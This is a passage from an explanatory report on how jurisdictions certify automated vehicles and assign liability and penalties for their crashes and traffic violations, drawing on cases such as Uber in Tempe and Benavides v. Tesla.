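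States decide whether a driverless car may operate. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rules of ten jurisdictions into three broad models. Georgia and North Carolina require only registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require self-certification through an official channel, a plan for dealing with the police, and reporting after launch. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission before a driverless car can operate.

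The requirements for permission vary widely between jurisdictions. Texas began requiring permission only in September 2025 and sets brief conditions, such as a recording device in the car. The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver. California has the most elaborate scheme. Its Department of Motor Vehicles assesses the vehicle and the technology in stages: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers. Permission is tied to the conditions in which the company has certified the car to drive, which is why California could remove Waymo from freeways and leave it on city streets.

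### China's trials and national standard

China approves driving systems through trials. Under a scheme four ministries announced in November 2023, a carmaker and the organisation that will use its cars apply together, and the local city government must agree. The Level 3 saloons approved in December 2025 are therefore restricted to designated roads and speeds.

China's mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4 is meant to apply this more generally. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate told the UN forum in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. A non-binding UN text can thus become a condition of sale in the world's largest car market, probably with more numerical requirements.

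| Regime | What somebody must judge before the car drives | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Whether the company's safety management and safety case are sound | A national approval authority |
| European Union | The same, plus performance in listed scenarios | A national approval authority, then the member state for local use |
| Britain | Whether the car drives safely and legally without monitoring | A minister, under principles laid before Parliament |
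| United States, federal | Whether the equipment meets federal standards | The manufacturer |
| California | Whether the technology is ready for each stage, and whether it may carry passengers | Two state agencies |
| China, trials | Whether a named model and its user are ready for named roads | National ministries, with the city's agreement |

### How far the AI Act's human-oversight duty reaches

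Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. Automated cars seem an obvious case for this requirement.

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to robotaxis. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval laws, from most of the act's requirements. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A robotaxi company therefore can't fail type approval for breaching Article 14, though a later vehicle regulation might contain a similar duty.

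So far there is little sign of one. The preamble to the March 2026 amendment on self-parking does not mention the AI Act, though the Commission wrote it before the duty to take the act into account applied. At the UN, a group listing common practices for AI had not yet decided whether to add human oversight to the list, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission's research centre had suggested aligning the text with the AI Act.

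Applying Article 14 of the EU AI Act in full to self-driving cars would change less than it might seem. The article asks for oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and context, and it would not require a person to approve each of a car's actions. Existing vehicle rules already give occupants a way to request a stop and, where the safety plan includes remote staff, a way to call them. The article's requirement that overseers understand what a system cannot do might be more useful.

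### Whether approval is the public's consent

Defenders of public approval say it is how a democracy agrees to shared risks. Elected legislators set the terms, officials with the necessary expertise apply them, and voters can remove the legislators. An authority can also demand evidence too technical for any passenger to understand, and act for everyone at once when something goes wrong. On this view, the approval authority represents the woman at the kerb better than any rider who tapped "agree" would.

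The argument is strongest for Britain, where Parliament set the aims. It is weaker for a UN forum in which ministry experts negotiate alongside industry bodies. It is weaker still in Georgia, where legislators authorised a category of vehicle, but no authority has judged this specific car or was required to find out whether it drives well.

The first of critics' three main complaints about the approvals is that the manufacturer supplies nearly all the evidence. It designs the tests, runs the simulations and writes the safety case, while the authority carries out spot checks. This can go wrong even when the company is honest, because engineers who believe in their product tend to test what they expect to work. Six months before Cruise lost its permits, it was confident enough to claim that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers.

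For the most part, only the manufacturer knows a driving system well enough to produce the evidence for its approval. Regulators can check that evidence by repeating a sample of tests on scenes the company has not seen, and by comparing the company's predictions with what happens on the road. Britain's act also makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it. These measures work only if an authority has staff who can find the weak point in a long technical argument, and such people can be hard to recruit because companies pay them well.

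Another complaint is that approval soon goes out of date, because the company may replace the software within weeks. The EU and the UN require manufacturers to identify software versions and control updates, so that they return to the authority with any change that affects the approval. But it is hard to predict which changes matter. In an end-to-end network, retraining to improve one behaviour can alter others, and Japan has told the UN group that such systems make it difficult to trace the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid reapproving every model update.

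Letting companies install safety fixes before regulators approve them is sensible because a slow approval process could delay a fix for a known danger. But Waymo's June fix did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, which is a reason for some caution. A company could instead install urgent restrictions at once, such as keeping cars off a type of road, and wait for approval before lifting them. An update that only restricts what the car may do rarely needs as much scrutiny as one that expands it.

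The third complaint comes from residents. Ahsan and colleagues record that Texas and Pennsylvania forbid their cities to regulate driverless vehicles, and that Californian cities have very little power over them. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. The city objected, and its fire chief had described cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Less than two months after the vote, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street. The governor appoints the commissioners, so San Franciscans who disagreed with the decision could not vote them out.

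Supporters of state control argue that a car can't sensibly obey different technical rules in every town, and that local politicians may be protecting taxi drivers rather than pedestrians. A city that keeps out a safer car also exposes its residents to more danger. These are good reasons not to let each town judge the software, but less convincing reasons to deny towns any say over where the cars stop, how many operate near a hospital, or whether they may use a street during the school run.

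Whether a system can drive competently can be decided separately from whether people should accept it on a particular street. The first is a technical question, so a Dutch engineer's answer may be perfectly good in Lyon. The engineer can't settle the second for the people of Lyon, and the EU's rules leave it to member states. In Britain, a permit for a taxi-like service requires the consent of the local licensing authority, and China's trials need the city's agreement. These arrangements let people on the street complain to someone nearby who can refuse the service, though they can't veto it themselves.

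## Who answers for a wrong decision

When an automated car makes a wrong decision, somebody has to compensate whoever was hurt, somebody may deserve punishment, and somebody has to fix the system. These may be different people or companies.

Paying for the damage from a crash, punishing someone for it and correcting the fault that caused it can be separate responsibilities. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the crash to tiny rounding errors, which a diagnostic check could mistake for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Paying for a traffic sign is easy, and it is hard to see whom a court should have punished for a rounding error.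 But the fault needed correcting at once, and only the company could do it. California withdrew Pony.ai's permit, the company corrected the code, and the resulting recall covered three cars.

Serious crashes cause more trouble because people tend to accept a single answer to the separate questions of who should be punished, who should compensate the victims, and who must explain and fix the fault. Convicting a driver doesn't repair the software, and a company that pays the victim's family may never have to explain what went wrong.

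### The moral crumple zone

After a crash, attention usually goes first to whoever was nearest the controls, and that person can be unfairly blamed for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a collision to protect the people inside, but here the blame falls on a person and protects the technology.

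One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, surrounded by alarms, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This mistake made the accident much worse. However, the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

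Elish argues that the operators were blamed out of proportion to their control, while designers, managers and regulators who had at least as much control largely escaped blame. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The two things to check after a car crash are therefore what the person at the wheel could realistically have changed and whether anyone else who could have changed as much went unpunished.

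### The prosecution after Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's test car, was looking down as it approached Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. The criminal case took more than five years, and only Vasquez was charged.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Arizona's Yavapai County, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She handled the case because the prosecutor's office for Tempe had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. Polk gave no detailed reasons, and she decided eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions about how Uber managed safety. Companies are also harder to prosecute than people. Arizona prosecutors generally have to show that directors or senior managers took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it, whereas the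 evidence against Vasquez included a video of her looking away from the road.

A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the television show on her phone, not watching it, and had looked down to check work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

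Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and watching the road was her whole job, so the prosecution was defensible on that point. The case fits Elish's second test much better. Uber had delayed the emergency braking, cut the crew to one and rarely checked on its operators. Those decisions also contributed to Herzberg's death, but no one stood trial for them.

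### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a flashing red light and past a stop sign at about 62 mph, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was severely injured. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, records that the Tesla had detected the stop sign and the parked car. But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

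Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a restriction that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes two tests that Florida courts use to judge a design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe. Under both tests, the court has to judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019.

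In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, more than four-fifths of the $243 million it was ordered to pay.

The Chamber argues in its brief that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented what McGee did, and that the missing features were not industry custom. This is fair for the braking but less convincing for the other two, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways since 2017. It is harder to say whether either would have helped. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have reached for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argue that he took the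 risk because he believed the car would keep him safe. He told the jury he had expected it to warn him and brake.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the whole award to about $172 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation counts. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash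 Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending.

McGee does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone well, because he had a great deal of control, as he was steering and accelerating, and the jury did not put all the blame on him. A civil jury has an advantage here because it can divide fault by percentages, while a criminal court must find each defendant guilty or not guilty and can consider only those a prosecutor has charged. But the verdict requires Tesla only to pay, without changing anything. The 2023 Autopilot recall came from a separate NHTSA investigation.

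### One crash under four sets of rules

Suppose again that a car driving itself through a town at dusk brakes too late for a woman in a dark coat. This time she survives with a badly broken leg. Her losses come to 200,000 in the local currency, and a court finds her 20% to blame for stepping out without looking.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay her first. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself on a public road, but not that anybody was careless. After the deduction for her share of the blame, she receives £160,000. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner had failed to install a safety-critical software update, the insurer could refuse to pay for the owner's injuries, but would still have to pay for hers.

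Once the relevant parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, the user-in-charge will be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed, they will answer for the driving as any other driver would. Otherwise, the authorised company answers to the regulator, which can order it to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents to find out what happened, without deciding who is to blame.

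German law starts with the keeper, the person or firm that runs the car, usually its owner. The keeper is liable for the woman's injuries even without being at fault, and she can claim her €160,000 directly from the keeper's insurer. The legal maximum for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million when the car was driving itself, twice the usual limit.

Since 2021, a driverless car in Germany must also have a technical supervisor, a qualified person outside the car who need not watch it continuously but must be able to switch it off and to approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor did nothing wrong in the dusk crash, because the car sent no request for approval. If the car had requested approval to drive round a parked bus and the supervisor had carelessly granted it, the supervisor could be personally liable, so the keeper must also insure against that liability.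 Of these laws, this one comes closest to having a named person authorise an individual manoeuvre. It could also create a new moral crumple zone, because the supervisor sees only what the car sends.

The United States has no national scheme for compensating her. She would have to prove under state law that the operator was careless or the car defective, and would probably need expensive experts to do it. She might argue, for example, that a reasonable alternative design would have braked at a 20% probability of a pedestrian instead of 50%. If she succeeded in Arizona, she would receive $160,000. In North Carolina, where a claimant's own carelessness generally defeats a negligence claim, she could get nothing. Many such cases settle, which spares her a trial but often keeps the evidence private.

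The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also lets her claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. She must prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. If the manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the car was defective. A court can make the same presumption if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

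Because this is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. Cars sold before that date generally stay under the 1985 rules, so it will take years for the new rules to cover most cars on the road, although a large enough software update might bring an older car under them.

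| Rules | Who pays her | Who can face a penalty | Who must correct the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The car's insurer, who may recover the money | The authorised company, or a user who ignores a request to take over | The authorised company |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The keeper, supervisor or manufacturer, for failing in their own duties | The manufacturer, with the keeper responsible for maintenance |
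| United States | Whoever she can prove careless, or the maker of a defective car | A human driver if there is one, or a company through punitive damages | The manufacturer, usually through a recall |
| EU product directive | The manufacturer | Nobody, because it only provides compensation | Other laws decide |

### London's supervised robotaxis

On 3 September 2026 Uber began offering rides in London in cars driven by software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. The London law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the 2018 Act probably doesn't cover these cars.

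In law, a car is driving itself only when nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A car that needs a safety driver to monitor it therefore does not meet the definition. The act also covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, and the government had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

If the 2018 Act does not apply, an injured person has to show that someone was negligent or that the car was defective. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) when a woman steps out 15 m ahead. Software that starts braking after 0.25 seconds would stop the car in 14.6 m. A fully attentive safety driver who takes 0.65 seconds to start braking would need 20 m. If the software fails to react, the car will hit her even if the safety driver does everything right.

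The woman then can't easily blame the driver, who had no reasonable chance to prevent the crash. She has to pursue the companies that made the car and its software, and establish what went wrong inside it. Having a driver there to make the ride safer has made her claim harder, because an insurer would have paid her without these steps if the same software had been driving an authorised car with nobody supervising.

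Uber, Wayve or an insurer might well pay without contesting the claim, since a reluctant payout to a pedestrian would be terrible publicity for a new service, but that depends on their goodwill. If a claimant has to go to court, Anthony Gold expects the essential evidence to include the sensor recordings, the software logs and any record of the safety driver intervening. The firm also expects the law to oblige companies to supply this evidence early. It would be simpler still if the government required anyone running a supervised trial to accept the insurer-pays-first rule.

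### Traffic offences with nobody to ticket

Most wrong decisions on the road hurt nobody, and police punish human drivers for the more obvious ones with fines and penalty points. In 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Their department said they could not ticket it because "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

California had already passed a law to close this gap. The original bill would have let police ticket driverless cars, but legislators weakened it before it passed, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. Since 1 July 2026 an officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

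1. The officer may tell the car's remote staff that a notice is coming, and leaves it in the car with the registration papers.
2. The company must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.
3. The department reviews the incident and can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.
4. If the company can't correct the behaviour, or it keeps happening, the department can restrict or suspend its permit. A company that fails to pass on a notice in time risks its permit too.

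The notice California issues when a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule carries no fine or points. It goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour, the department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). California in effect treats a robotaxi's illegal U-turn as a fault for the manufacturer to repair, whereas it would punish a human driver for the same turn. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares this to how regulators handle a power plant that breaches its pollution permit.

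Waymo's parking record suggests that ordinary fines would do little to change how robotaxi companies behave. Parking tickets go to a car's registered owner, so cities can already issue them to robotaxis. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines totalling nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket. The fleet was growing, so this does not prove that fines have no effect, but they have not stopped Waymo from getting thousands more tickets. Waymo has much more to lose from a restriction on its permit, as the order that took its cars off California's freeways showed.

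The 2026 rules also let the department impose penalties short of suspending or revoking a permit, by limiting the number of cars, their hours, the weather they drive in or the roads they use. Until this year it had no such option, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

It is too early to say how well the notices work. The department's memo doesn't provide for publishing them, though this would cost little, so it is hard for outsiders to count how many the police have issued since July or learn what followed. Without that information, residents can't tell whether the department is enforcing the rules or only filing paperwork.

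Arizona already lets police issue citations involving driverless cars, as Jacobs notes, while many places have no clear procedure for moving violations. California will also penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, under a law that takes effect in July 2028, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. That limit is lenient when a car is blocking an ambulance.

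### What carmakers say they will accept

At the US Senate hearing in February 2026, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, was asked about responsibility for crashes. He said Tesla would accept responsibility for any "software error", much as a driver now takes liability for a mistake, according to SlashGear.

Tesla's promise to senators applies only if someone establishes that there was a software error, and Tesla holds most of the evidence. In the Benavides case, the company maintains that there was no defect. The promise also fits driverless cars far better than supervised ones, where Tesla can say that the driver should have corrected whatever the software did. An injured pedestrian can't enforce a statement to senators as a contract, though it would be awkward for Tesla to disown it.

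Other companies have gone further in their public statements. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving autonomously. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, it said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving. BYD promised in 2025 to cover losses from its automated parking in China without making owners claim on their own insurance.

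These promises are welcome, but they mostly cover situations where the risk is small or the cars are few. Automated parking happens at walking pace, and few people can buy a car with Drive Pilot. Far more cars use supervised driving on ordinary streets, where manufacturers generally insist that the driver is responsible. A company's willingness to accept liability is still a useful sign of how far it trusts its software, and probably a better one than its advertising.

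### Whether liability can make up for missing control

One argument for holding the company liable is that it can change a braking threshold for every car overnight. A pedestrian can't adjust the threshold, and a supervising driver usually can't react in time to correct the car's braking. If the company always pays for the harm, it has a strong reason to set the threshold well, even though nobody approves each braking decision.

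Suppose a self-driving system's weakness at dusk causes injuries that cost $8 million a year, and driving more slowly after sunset would prevent them for $5 million. A company that pays for all the injuries will slow its cars down. If juries assign it only a third of the fault, as in Benavides, it pays about $2.6 million and saves money by leaving the cars as they are. This is a reason to make whoever controls the software pay the full cost when the car has no real driver. The argument is weaker when there is one, since drivers like McGee need a reason to keep their eyes on the road.

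The Chamber of Commerce warns in its brief that large awards act as a tax on innovation. It has a point about driver assistance, because a manufacturer pays for some of the crashes its system contributes to but earns nothing directly from the crashes it prevents. Heavy liability could therefore discourage a feature that saves lives overall. Lawyers for injured people told the appeals court that liability instead rewards companies for building safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Their argument is the better one for a robotaxi company, which bears the cost of its own crashes and so saves money on every crash it prevents.

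The same figures can be used to argue against this approach. If slowing down cost $12 million instead of $5 million, the company would save money by continuing to injure people and compensating them. Although an economist might call that efficient, the people with broken legs would never have accepted the risk or seen the calculation behind it. A regulator, by contrast, could ban the cars from driving at that speed after dark, whatever the cost to the company.

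Liability also depends on someone being harmed. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, which was dangerous, and the company had known about the behaviour for months. But the cars hit nobody, so there was no injury to compensate and little for a court to do. It took a regulator with power over the permit to stop the behaviour. And when the law makes an individual liable for something she could not have prevented, it assigns blame without adding any control, which is Elish's complaint.

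On balance, clear liability is a good replacement for one thing a driver used to provide, someone who bears the consequences of bad driving. It works best when it falls on the company that can change the car. Liability does much less to make anyone explain a decision. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family before the end of March 2018, but the full public account of what went wrong came from the NTSB's investigation, which finished in November 2019.
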